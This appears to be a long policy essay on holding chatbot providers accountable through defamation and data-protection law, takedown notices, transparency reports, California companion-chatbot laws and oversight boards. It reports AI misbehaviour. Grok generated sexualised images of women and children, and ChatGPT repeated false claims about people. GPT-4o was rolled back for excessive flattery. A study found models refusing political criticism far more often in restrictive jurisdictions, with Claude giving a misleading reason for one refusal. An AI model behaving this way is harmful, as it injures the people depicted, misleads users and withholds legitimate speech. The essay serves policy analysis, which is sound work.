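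Defamation law has given claimants limited help so far. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued in the US state of Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes. A claimant might do better if the company received a precise notice and the model still repeated the falsehood to people who believed it.

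Data protection law applies whether or not a company counts as a host. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected or erased, whoever wrote the text. The Austrian privacy group noyb has used it twice against OpenAI. Its April 2024 complaint concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had replied that it could block information about the person but could not correct the date. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his own children. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the claim, but noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model.

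Even when someone complains about a clear error, it is awkward to fix. The provider can suppress the person's name, which is too broad, or try to correct the model, which is hard to verify. The person also has to find out about the statement before they can complain. The Norwegian man learned what ChatGPT said about him because he asked it about himself, but most people don't know what chatbots tell others about them.

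### Shared chats, custom bots and Grok's images

Notices suit shared ChatGPT links and public custom GPTs because both have public addresses. However, OpenAI has a weaker claim to be a neutral host of a shared ChatGPT answer than Facebook has when a user copies the same answer there. The shared link leads to a page that OpenAI's own model partly wrote, whereas the copy on Facebook is an ordinary user post. OpenAI could still argue that the user chose to publish the page.

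The largest test of notices against AI output involved images. In late December 2025, X began letting users ask Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted (PPC Land, *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images*). Users had it undress women and children, and the results appeared in public threads. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a CCDH estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

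These images met every condition for a notice. Strangers could see them, each had a web address, many were plainly illegal, and the people in them wanted them removed. X could take down any reported picture, but a user could ask Grok for another within seconds. Removal could not keep up, so regulators turned their attention to Grok itself.

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened a case to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the network, including whether X submitted a risk report beforehand (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case does not focus on how X handled individual notices. As of 3 December, Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome.

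Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January but explained three weeks later that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The UK's Online Safety Act covers material that users share with one another or find through search. Apart from pornography, it mostly leaves out what a chatbot produces for one person. The law could therefore cover a picture posted in a public thread but not the same picture in a private chat.

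Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, reports that the regulator has narrowed the case to illegal content and has made no findings yet. The duties at issue include both takedown and proportionate measures to stop people from encountering intimate image abuse at all. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that in tests Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, but it did not make clear who ran the tests.

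A Dutch court has gone furthest. Offlimits, a nonprofit that works against online sexual abuse, sent the companies behind X and Grok a demand letter on 4 February. PPC Land reports that the letter at first received no substantive response, and Offlimits went to court. On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court issued a preliminary order against generating or distributing sexual images that undress people in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could use it to make illicit images. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, and the companies must tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied.

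That order supplies most of what the notice procedure lacks for chatbots. It targets what the model can do, covers images that nobody has made yet, and entitles the complainant to an answer. But an organisation with lawyers had to sue to get it, and the order rested on a harm that anyone could recognise from a single picture.

Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is seeking something similar for herself. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she wants a court to make xAI, which developed Grok, build permanent safeguards into it. She is also asking xAI to delete the existing images of her, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). She needs both remedies because deleting the existing images would not stop Grok from generating new ones.

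Old images can also stay online. xAI announced technical restrictions in January, but in June Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's own website. Ordinary takedown could have removed them, since they were published files at fixed addresses.

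xAI has meanwhile tried to hold a user responsible. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports. The man wrote the prompts, so he clearly bears some of the blame. But a host's usual defence is that it only stored what somebody else had made, and that is difficult to say about a picture that the company's own model drew. The Amsterdam court directed its order at the companies. The user's role also makes image abuse a poor guide to persuasion and dependency, because neither Marta nor Jonas asked for the outcome that harmed them.

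### Appeals by users whom a chatbot refused or a provider banned

Appeals on social networks mostly come from people whose posts the company has removed. The nearest equivalents for a chatbot are users whose requests the model declined and users whose accounts the provider closed.

A refusal is hard to appeal in any useful way. Say a nurse asks how much of a drug would be toxic and the model declines to answer. Article 17 requires a host to give reasons when it restricts a user's content or suspends its service "in whole or in part", and one declined question hardly amounts to either. By the time a reviewer agreed with her, she would have looked the figure up elsewhere or rephrased the question. Overruling one refusal also wouldn't change how the model responds to the next nurse. If the model regularly refuses such questions, the provider can find out more reliably by testing it on many legitimate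 medical questions than by waiting for appeals.

Learning mainly from complaints is also risky. People whom the model has refused know it and are often annoyed, while people it has given slanted answers or made dependent usually don't know. A provider that relied on complaints to adjust its model would hear a lot about excessive caution and very little about the harms in Marta's and Jonas's cases.

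Account closures suit an appeal much better because the company has made one decision about one person, a record of the reasons exists, and a successful appeal restores the account. Without the account, the user may lose paid work, custom GPTs and years of saved conversations. OpenAI's report on 2024 describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and may close the account after repeated misuse. Human reviewers typically judge the individual violations, and users who lose their accounts can generally appeal to a person. A check like this seems necessary because social platforms often reverse their decisions on appeal.

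An appeal of this kind requires a reviewer to read private conversations, sometimes long ones, to tell a crime novelist from someone planning a crime. If the reviewer gets it wrong, the user's only remaining option may be a court. The DSA's rules on complaints and outside dispute settlement bind only online platforms, so a ChatGPT user could probably invoke them to contest a decision about a public custom GPT, but perhaps not the loss of the account itself.

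## Transparency reports

Published statistics could show how common a problem with a chatbot is, which a single complaint cannot. EU law already requires platforms to publish many statistics, but these mostly count the actions companies took on users' content, which leaves out most of what happens in a chatbot conversation.

### What platforms count

Companies used to lay out their DSA transparency reports in different ways. Since July 2025 they have had to collect data for a common template, and the first reports in this format were due in February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Providers break the figures down by type of content, country and month, and give median response times.

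Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) follows the template and has eleven sheets. Four cover orders from national authorities, notices, action Snap took on its own initiative against illegal content, and action it took against breaches of its terms. Others cover appeals, automated tools, moderation staff and monthly users. The rest contain the report's identifying details, the category names and written explanations.

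Online platforms must also send the Commission the statements of reasons they give users, and the Commission publishes these in a database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci collected 630 million statements that the eight largest social networks submitted for the second half of 2025 (*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, 2026). Each entry records facts such as the grounds for the decision but does not contain or identify the post, so outsiders can count the decisions but cannot check whether any was right.

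All eight networks had problems with their data. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay over the whole period was 31 days. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reports that X had earlier mentioned automated moderation in its transparency reports but recorded no automated decisions in the database.

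Even accurate counts would not show how much harm remained. Say a network removes two million hateful posts in six months, after one million in the previous six. Users may have posted twice as much hate, or the network may have installed a better classifier or widened its rules, so the same increase could reflect a worse problem or better moderation. A reader would need to know how many hateful posts people still saw, and the template has no column for that.

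Detection methods also vary. Kieran Maynard, whose website compiles the reports, found that automated detection accounted for anywhere from 0% to about 99% of the actions the largest platforms took on their own initiative under their terms.

### OpenAI's report for 2025

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists five services: ChatGPT, its search feature, the catalogue of custom GPTs, a developer forum, and Sora 1, which generates short videos. OpenAI received no orders from EU authorities that year to act against illegal content or hand over information. It gives its counts of notices, own-initiative actions and appeals in an accompanying spreadsheet, and explains in the cover letter how it compiled them.

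Some of OpenAI's counting rules could mislead a casual reader. OpenAI sorts notices by what the person reporting alleged, even if its reviewers reached a different conclusion. It counts removing an item and closing the account behind it as two actions. It also counts warnings to users as "suspension" of the service, so not everyone counted there lost access.

Response times need similar care, because OpenAI calculates the median for a broad category from the medians of its subcategories, ignoring how many notices each one received. Suppose a category has two subcategories, one with 1,000 notices that OpenAI typically handled in one hour and one with three notices that typically took 99 hours. The published median for the category would be 50 hours, although almost everyone waited about an hour.

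More basically, the DSA's definition of content moderation does not cover the model's own replies. OpenAI said that its report on 2024 covered, for ChatGPT itself, account terminations over content and moderation of particular features. The 2025 cover letter defines "measures" as actions that affect access to information or to the service, plus training and assistance for human moderators. This definition does not clearly include retraining the model.

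If a thousand people reported a dangerous answer about medication and OpenAI then fixed the model, the spreadsheet would include the notices but have no column for the fix, though OpenAI could mention it in the written part. The Center for Countering Digital Hate filed 20 reports during this period to test OpenAI's form. At best, the spreadsheet includes them in a total, with no record of what ChatGPT had written.

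OpenAI published the report under both Article 15 and Article 24 of the DSA. Article 24 binds only online platforms, so OpenAI seems either to accept that part of its service is an online platform, most likely the GPT catalogue or the forum, or to be reporting under that article as a precaution. ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine will require reports every six months instead of every year, but more frequent counts of the same actions would not fill the gap.

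### Child sexual abuse material

Counting works much better for material that is illegal in itself. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) between January and June 2026.

A sexual image of a child is illegal regardless of who uploads it or what they told the chatbot beforehand. A reviewer can judge the file without reading months of conversation, and software can compare it with databases of known images. US companies must also by law report what they find. Each item counted is therefore easy to identify and has a clear response, which is rarely true of a conversation that makes someone more dependent on the chatbot.

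Even so, the total does not measure how much of this material users upload or try to create. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, reported only 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025. At that time, Anthropic (2025) described matching uploads against known images. In a later version of the cited page, Anthropic also describes classifiers, which can find images nobody has catalogued. Adding classifiers can raise the count even if users' behavior stays the same. OpenAI was already using both methods in 2024, and it probably has many more users, so the gap between the two companies' figures is weak evidence of which chatbot people misuse more.

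### Figures from Anthropic and companion apps

Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024, and the total fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025. It rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, according to *Public Data. Public Sources*, No AI Lockout's collection of such disclosures. These totals do not separate fraud from violence or self-harm, so neither the fall nor the rise shows whether Claude's users became safer.

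Anthropic reversed about 3% to 4% of appealed bans in each period, while platforms reversed 30% of contested decisions, according to the Commission's figures. Anthropic's bans may be more accurate, or its reviewers may be harder to persuade. The comparison is rough because the platforms' figure includes decisions about single posts.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) calls the EU template "not always suitable". The company considers only some aspects of its Claude.ai service to be within the DSA's scope. It separately describes the training that shapes Claude's replies as a protection that also applies outside that scope.

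Companion app companies have disclosed more when legally required to. In October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent legal notices to four of them. The table, based on eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, shows how many reports worldwide each company confirmed as breaches of its terms between July and September 2025.

| App | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Self-harm |
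|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 |
| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chub AI | Not mentioned in its terms | 47 | Not specifically mentioned in its terms |

A company can evidently get a low count by doing very little moderation. Character.AI looks worst, but it was the only one of the four that directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. It was also the most popular of the four among Australian children, and more users generally send more reports. Chub AI did not look for self-harm in users' messages and had no specific rule against encouraging it, so it had no breaches to confirm. Neither Chub AI nor Nomi had dedicated safety or moderation staff.

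eSafety learned more from its questions about safeguards, such as whether a company checked its models' outputs or tested all of them for dangerous behaviour. The answers exposed weaknesses that the complaint figures would have hidden, and some companies announced changes after receiving the notices. Chub AI withdrew from Australia.

### A dependent user in the EU template

Jonas, whose evening chats with a chatbot grew over several months to three hours a night, would barely appear in the DSA template. No authority knows about his evenings, so none issues an order. He doesn't want to report a chatbot he likes, and neither he nor the chatbot has broken a rule that would lead the company to act on its own. The company has made no decision against him, so he has nothing to appeal. The sheet on automated tools describes how well those tools detect violations, and he hasn't committed any.

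He could still appear among the monthly users, but only as one person, the same as somebody who asked for a soup recipe and never came back. If his chatbot is ChatGPT, he would count only if he had used its search features.

If he wrote one night that he saw no point in going on and the chatbot gave him a crisis line number, a company that counted such referrals would record one. Its total would still leave out the months in which he stopped sleeping properly and stopped answering his sister's calls.

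### What a fitting report would publish

A report that could reveal cases like Jonas's would start with prevalence, the share of users or conversations in which a problem occurs. For example, a provider might report that 0.4% of its adult users showed signs of harmful emotional reliance in March, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 0.7%. The range is essential because the classifiers used to produce such figures make mistakes. If the next report gave 0.5%, readers could see that the difference might be noise.

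The report would also need to show how long and how often people use the chatbot. An average would hide heavy users like Jonas among the millions of people who ask two questions a week. The report would be more useful if it gave the share of users who spend more than two hours a day on personal conversation, and how many of them still do so three months later. Heavy use is not harmful in itself, but a sudden rise in the number of heavy users would be a good reason to look more closely.

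Results by age group matter because a low overall rate can hide a high one among teenagers. eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, and a fifth of those users did so at least daily. Only 8% of the children had used a dedicated companion, but just over half of the users had turned to an assistant or companion for companion-type purposes, such as advice or talking about their feelings. A report limited to companion apps would miss much of this use. Providers would also have to explain how they know users' ages. None of the four apps eSafety questioned had robust age checks, and a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 would be counted as an adult, making the children's figures look better and the adult figures worse.

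A transparency report should show how accurately a safeguard acted as well as how often. A chatbot that showed 10,000 crisis messages may have reached nearly every user in danger or missed most of them. The provider should estimate how many conversations called for a message, how many of those received one, and how often the message appeared when it wasn't needed.

Finally, the provider should give these figures for each major model update, before and after release. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Judiciary for California's legislature, describes how OpenAI in 2025 rolled back a version of its GPT-4o model that users found excessively flattering. A yearly average could easily hide such a short-lived fault, even if it affected millions of people.

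None of these usage figures would help much with Marta, who asked a chatbot about a tram referendum, because her chats were neither long nor frequent. To report on persuasion, the provider would have to publish tests of how each model version treats the two sides of contested questions. It would also have to publish the questions, so that people who disagree about what is fair could judge the answers.

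Providers already hold most of the data needed for the dependency figures, and they can publish totals for large groups without revealing anything about one person. Figures for small groups would be riskier. For instance, a provider should not publish a figure for 13-year-olds with delusions in Malta, because it might describe a single child.

### California's companion chatbot law

SB 243, a California law passed in 2025, creates a reporting duty specifically for chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. From 1 July 2027, their operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online.

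According to Health Law Advisor's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, operators must report how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and for stopping the chatbot from producing responses about suicide, and they must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation.

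Only the referral count partly matches an item on the list above. It covers half of the item on safeguards, because operators do not have to estimate how many users needed a referral. The law requires no figures on prevalence, time spent, age groups or model updates. The first reports will presumably cover 2026, and by the time the public sees them, many operators will have replaced the models involved. Jonas would not appear in the reports unless he mentioned suicide or self-harm.

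An earlier draft, reproduced by LegiPlex, was better in some respects. It would have required regular outside audits and made operators report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up suicide. Counting how often the chatbot raised the subject would have measured the model's own behaviour, which almost nothing in the EU template does. Counting detections could have shown what share of detected cases led to referrals, although an operator with poor detection would still have looked good.

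SB 243 also requires operators to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours during continuing conversations. Operators must time these users' sessions to do this, so publishing how many of them reach three hours would take little extra work, but the law does not require it.

The state has since gone further for children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The law imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm. According to the bill's authors in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, operators must also assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot and take reasonable measures against emotionally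 manipulative outputs that foster reliance and isolate children from family and friends.

This is much closer to dependency harm, but it leaves SB 243's reporting duty unchanged. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1119*, the bill amends SB 243's section on crisis procedures and break reminders and adds a new chapter. Independent auditors will check operators' compliance with the new rules. Their reports will be confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), but the state's attorney general will publish a yearly report on the audits from 2028. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in June required that report to include compliance rates. These rates again describe what companies do, and an operator could follow every rule while more and more of its young users became dependent.

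### When a metric becomes a target

A common objection to publishing such figures is that companies will improve the number instead of the service. An operator that wants to report a high referral count to California can make its chatbot give a crisis line number whenever somebody mentions a bad day, until users stop reading it. One that wants a low count can make its crisis detection less sensitive. If regulators published average session length, an app could end each session after 50 minutes and invite the user to start another.

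Better metrics would make this harder. If an operator had to publish missed cases and false alarms together, giving every user the crisis line would reduce missed cases but increase false alarms. Total hours per user per week are harder to manipulate than session length. When a provider changes a classifier, it could run the old and new versions side by side for a few months so that readers don't mistake a change in definition for an improvement in safety.

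The objection also leaves out the targets companies already have. A subscription business will track daily use and renewals with or without regulation, and a chatbot that Jonas cannot stop using does well on both. Even a crude public measure of dependency would give managers a reason to care about something besides use and renewals.

Still, readers would have to take the company's word for its published prevalence figure unless outsiders could check it. Tessa and colleagues propose comparing platforms' entries in the EU database with the original content, which regulators and approved researchers can request under Article 40 of the DSA. In a similar check for chatbots, outsiders would label a sample of conversations and compare their results with the provider's.

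## Oversight boards

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pays for outside scrutiny of its moderation decisions through the Oversight Board. Some of the Board's members want AI companies to accept similar scrutiny, and in 2026 the Board began publishing its own research on language models.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Facebook announced the Oversight Board in 2018. According to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company had accepted that executives should not make important moderation decisions alone. The Board started work in 2020.

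Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, and trustees who are separate from the company decide how to spend the money. Meta cannot fire members. Its current and former employees cannot serve, nor can the spouses of current employees. The Board currently has 20 members from around the world, mostly experts in free speech and human rights.

The Board hears appeals from users and cases that Meta refers to it. According to The Living Library, it takes only the cases it believes will have the biggest lasting impact. It questions Meta, applies international human rights law alongside Meta's own rules, and publishes its reasons. Its rulings on posts bind Meta, but Meta may reject its policy recommendations as long as it responds to them publicly.

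The Board's recommendations can matter more than its rulings. In one case it reviewed the removal of an Instagram post about the prison isolation of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdish militant group PKK. The ruling concerned only that post, but the Board also recommended that Meta tell users when it removes content at a government's request. Meta began doing this in 2024, according to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Writing for Meta, Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that nearly all users now receive a notice when the company restricts their content for breaking local law.

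### Its record and its critics

By Turner's count, Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, but a response can be a refusal. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both Board members, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of recommendations "either whole or in part", a figure that comes from the Board's own count. According to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, the same 75% led Meta to agree to at least some changes. The figure therefore seems to include partial measures and promises, and it is unclear how many recommendations Meta has carried out in full.

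Meta can also ignore the Board on large questions. It did not consult the Board before it ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its hate speech rules in 2025. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta is now testing Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, in 16 Latin American countries. The Board has advised Meta to keep professional fact-checkers as well, but Meta does not have to follow that advice.

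Critics have long complained that the Board is slow and hears very few cases. Engadget counts more than 200 decisions in a little over five years, out of millions of requests, and some took months. Meta has given the Board more than $280 million, or over $1 million per decision, though the money also pays for policy work and the trust may not have spent it all. Hearing few cases is acceptable if the rulings guide many other decisions, as a supreme court's do, but this is much harder to achieve with a chatbot.

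The Board also depends on Meta's goodwill. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, calls it "a made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator". Douek points out that the Board's decisions look like court rulings but "technically bind no one". They have force because Meta promised to follow them.

Recent events support this criticism. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Meta had already significantly cut the Board's 2026 budget and was referring fewer cases to it. A Meta spokesperson told Engadget that the company had committed to funding the Board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed". The trust protects the money Meta has already paid in but cannot require Meta to contribute more.

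### A private conversation as a case

If an AI company adopted the same procedure, its board would not receive an appeal from Jonas, who by the fourth month was talking to a chatbot for three hours a night, because he likes the chatbot. The company could refer his conversations to the board itself, as Meta does with difficult posts. But the company would then choose which cases the board sees, and it would share a private record without Jonas's consent.

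Even if he agreed, the members might have to read a hundred hours of conversation, whereas a case about a Facebook post may depend on one picture and its caption. They would also have to publish their reasons. A board can describe a post freely in its decision because the author usually wrote it for others to see. Jonas's chats are private and cover his sleep, his job and his sister, who hasn't consented. The board could change the names and leave out details, but readers can only judge its reasoning if they know roughly what the chatbot wrote and when, and that much detail might let his sister recognise them both.

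The ruling would be hard to apply to anyone else. Suppose the board decided that by the third month the chatbot should have encouraged Jonas to return his sister's calls. When the Oversight Board rules on a post, Meta can apply the ruling to identical posts. No other user will have Jonas's conversation, and the same advice might be wrong for a woman whose family abuses her. The company would have to turn the ruling into a general rule for the model. The board would then be setting a product standard, which it could have done without Jonas's private messages.

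Like ordinary appeals, the case method suits account bans better. Turner reports that the Oversight Board has taken up its first review of how Meta disables accounts. A similar body could review bans by a chatbot provider, and could also rule on public material such as shared chats and custom bots.

### Reviewing rules and testing models

A board can review policy without a complainant or a private transcript. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" describing how it wants Claude to behave, and OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. A board could examine these much as the Oversight Board examines Meta's rules for posts. If a company instructs its chatbot to care about users' long-term well-being, the board could ask whether this ever means suggesting that a user stop for the night. It could then write test conversations to check whether the model acts in line with the answer.

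The Board's criticism of Meta's policy on manipulated media led the company to adopt new labels for AI-generated material, Engadget reports. The July 2026 study goes further by testing language models directly, including those of companies that have no agreement with the Board.

The researchers wanted to know whether laws against criticising a government affect what models write about it. They chose five jurisdictions that enforce such laws (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each, they picked four targets: a named leader, a public office, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

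They used seven prompts. Two were requests for criticism, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical limerick. Three were requests for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were requests for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing that violence.

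In March 2026 the researchers gave each prompt to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, five times per target. All the prompts were in English and came from an Australian internet address. Technical failures reduced the number of responses from a possible 14,000 to 13,524. Classifiers sorted the responses into refusals and answers, and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

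On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticize authorities in the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% in the permissive ones. Rates differed widely between models. The table shows the eight models whose combined rates the study reports in its text.

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
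| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The remaining two models were Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini. Three models showed almost no gap, so developers can evidently avoid it. The gap also appeared only in requests for criticism. For both groups of jurisdictions, models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time and refused more than 90% of requests involving violence.

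Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses show why the researchers needed so many comparisons. The model refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Saudi Arabia's crown prince, and in one refusal wrote that it couldn't create such a flyer about him "or any other specific political leader". Yet it wrote all five flyers criticising Donald Trump and all five criticising King Charles. A user who asked only about the crown prince would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

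The Board acknowledges most of the study's limits. The study cannot show whether the gap comes from training data, a company's deliberate choices or something else. The researchers tested the models through developer interfaces with optional safety filters switched off, so the results may not match what people see in chatbot apps. Several of the companies have released newer models since March.

Some of the refusals that the Board describes as extending repressive laws to users in free countries may have been clumsy attempts to protect a user in a repressive one. The flyer prompt began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume that the user meant to hand out the flyer there. In Thailand, a flyer against the king could put that user in prison. The limerick prompt mentioned no protest, and nearly all the models that refused anything refused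 flyers more often than poems.

The Board says Meta had no role in the research. The Board also commissioned an outside review from Duco Advisors, a consultancy. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) treats the study as evidence of a real problem. Calvert contrasts it with the US Federal Trade Commission's concern, considered speculative in the article, that AI companies secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers.

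### The Board's other AI projects and Meta's consent

The Oversight Board's project on chatbots for 13 to 17-year-olds is more closely related to dependency. *Governing Chatbots for 13 - 17 Year Olds* (2026) invited public comments until 2 June on how chatbots affect teenagers' rights and how well measures such as parental controls and age limits work. It also criticises companies that respond to the risks by simply shutting teenagers out. On 31 October, the Board's website still listed the resulting white paper as upcoming.

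On 1 October the Oversight Board announced another project, on *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), and published an open letter to AI companies. The Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) argues that any oversight body must be independent of the companies it oversees. The body also needs diverse members and cannot work in isolation, according to a summary in Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026).

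The Board can publish research and letters about any company, but it can't formally oversee one besides Meta unless Meta approves changes to the Board's governing documents. Talks about this began in autumn 2025. By April 2026 Meta had not agreed, Engadget reported, although some AI companies had privately signalled they were open to working with the Board. Meta had previously agreed to changes that let the Board's trust fund a new European body for settling moderation disputes. Extending the Board's work to AI companies is more awkward because Meta now competes with them, and Meta officials have briefed Board members on confidential details of Meta's moderation systems.

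Meta's hesitation is understandable, since few companies would want their confidential advisers to work for rivals. But Meta, itself an AI developer, can still block an experienced oversight body from serving other developers.

### The case for boards at AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos argue that by the time legislators have dealt with one generation of technology, companies have moved on to the next, so companies need independent bodies that can respond sooner, as well as laws. These bodies should issue reasoned, public decisions on whether a company is living up to its stated values. The company would have to obey some decisions and respond publicly to the rest.

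They also set conditions for independence. Funding should be irrevocable, and members should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. The company should not be able to change the standards for convenience. These could be international human rights law or commitments the company has already made, such as Claude's constitution. Yoshino and Lemos credit Suzanne Nossel, a fellow Board member, with the objection that Claude's constitution has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights. Nossel has continued to argue for outside oversight, for example in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026).

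All three have an interest in the outcome, because the Board needs new work and money. Nossel told Engadget she was not directly pitching the Board to Anthropic. People outside the Board have also voiced support, including a former OpenAI researcher who cited it as an example of the independent governance AI companies need.

A board may well act sooner than a parliament, but it may still be too slow for conversational AI. The Oversight Board can take months to rule on a single post, and an AI company may replace a model in that time. A board that ran its tests before each release would be more useful than one that ruled afterwards.

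Human rights law is a good standard for the July study because it strongly protects political criticism. It gives much less guidance on how a chatbot should treat a lonely adult who wants to keep talking. The Board's project on teenagers relies on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which covers health, play, privacy and access to information. The Board notes that these rights can conflict. A board dealing with dependency would need psychologists as well as experts on free speech, and it would have to work out much of the standard itself.

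A group of companies could solve the funding problem more easily than one company could. An article in Just Security proposes that companies whose products impose social costs should pay into a public interest fund, similar to the funds that extended internet access. If every large chatbot provider had to contribute, none could threaten the board by withdrawing its money. Requiring contributions would probably take a law, and Yoshino and Lemos hoped not to wait for one.

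### Company advisory councils

Some AI companies have set up bodies of their own. OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, with eight members who mostly study mental health, child development or people's use of technology. The council advises OpenAI on what healthy use of AI looks like. Its members know far more about dependency than most members of the Oversight Board do, and they can comment on a product while OpenAI is still designing it.

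But OpenAI chose the members, and it remains responsible for all decisions. The council cannot demand data or block a release, and OpenAI has not promised to publish the council's advice or respond to it in public. If the council warned that a new voice made lonely users stay longer, the public might never learn of the warning or OpenAI's response.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the company's board of directors, has more power. In 2024, OpenAI gave it authority to delay a model's release over safety concerns. As directors, its members should be able to get information that outside advisers cannot. But they also owe duties to the company, and the committee does not publish its decisions.

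Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints a majority of the company's directors. Yoshino and Lemos call it "genuinely innovative" but criticise its secrecy. Its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders keep some power to override it. Unlike the Oversight Board, the trust offers users no way to bring a complaint and publishes no rulings.

The simplest improvement would be for OpenAI to publish its expert council's recommendations and respond to each one, as Meta does for the Oversight Board. OpenAI could do this with little effort and without giving up control.

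### What a board could detect without company data

A board with no access to conversations could find some of the slant that leads to persuasion harm. The July study came close to this with its yes-or-no questions. Without any company handing over data, it found that all 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's responses about China's authorities were favourable to them.

Marta's case would be harder because researchers would first have to think of testing a local tram referendum, then imitate voters who mention their rent and return to the subject over six weeks. They could compare the models' replies for and against the tram, but they still wouldn't know how many real voters received slanted replies or changed their minds because of them.

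Such a board could assess little about users' dependency on a chatbot. It could pose as a lonely user and check whether the chatbot encourages him to see other people or tries to keep him talking. This would reveal risky behaviour in the model, which the board could reasonably ask the company to correct. But because the user is invented, the test could not show whether real users were losing sleep, withdrawing from family or being harmed in other ways. The board also could not tell how many users were affected.

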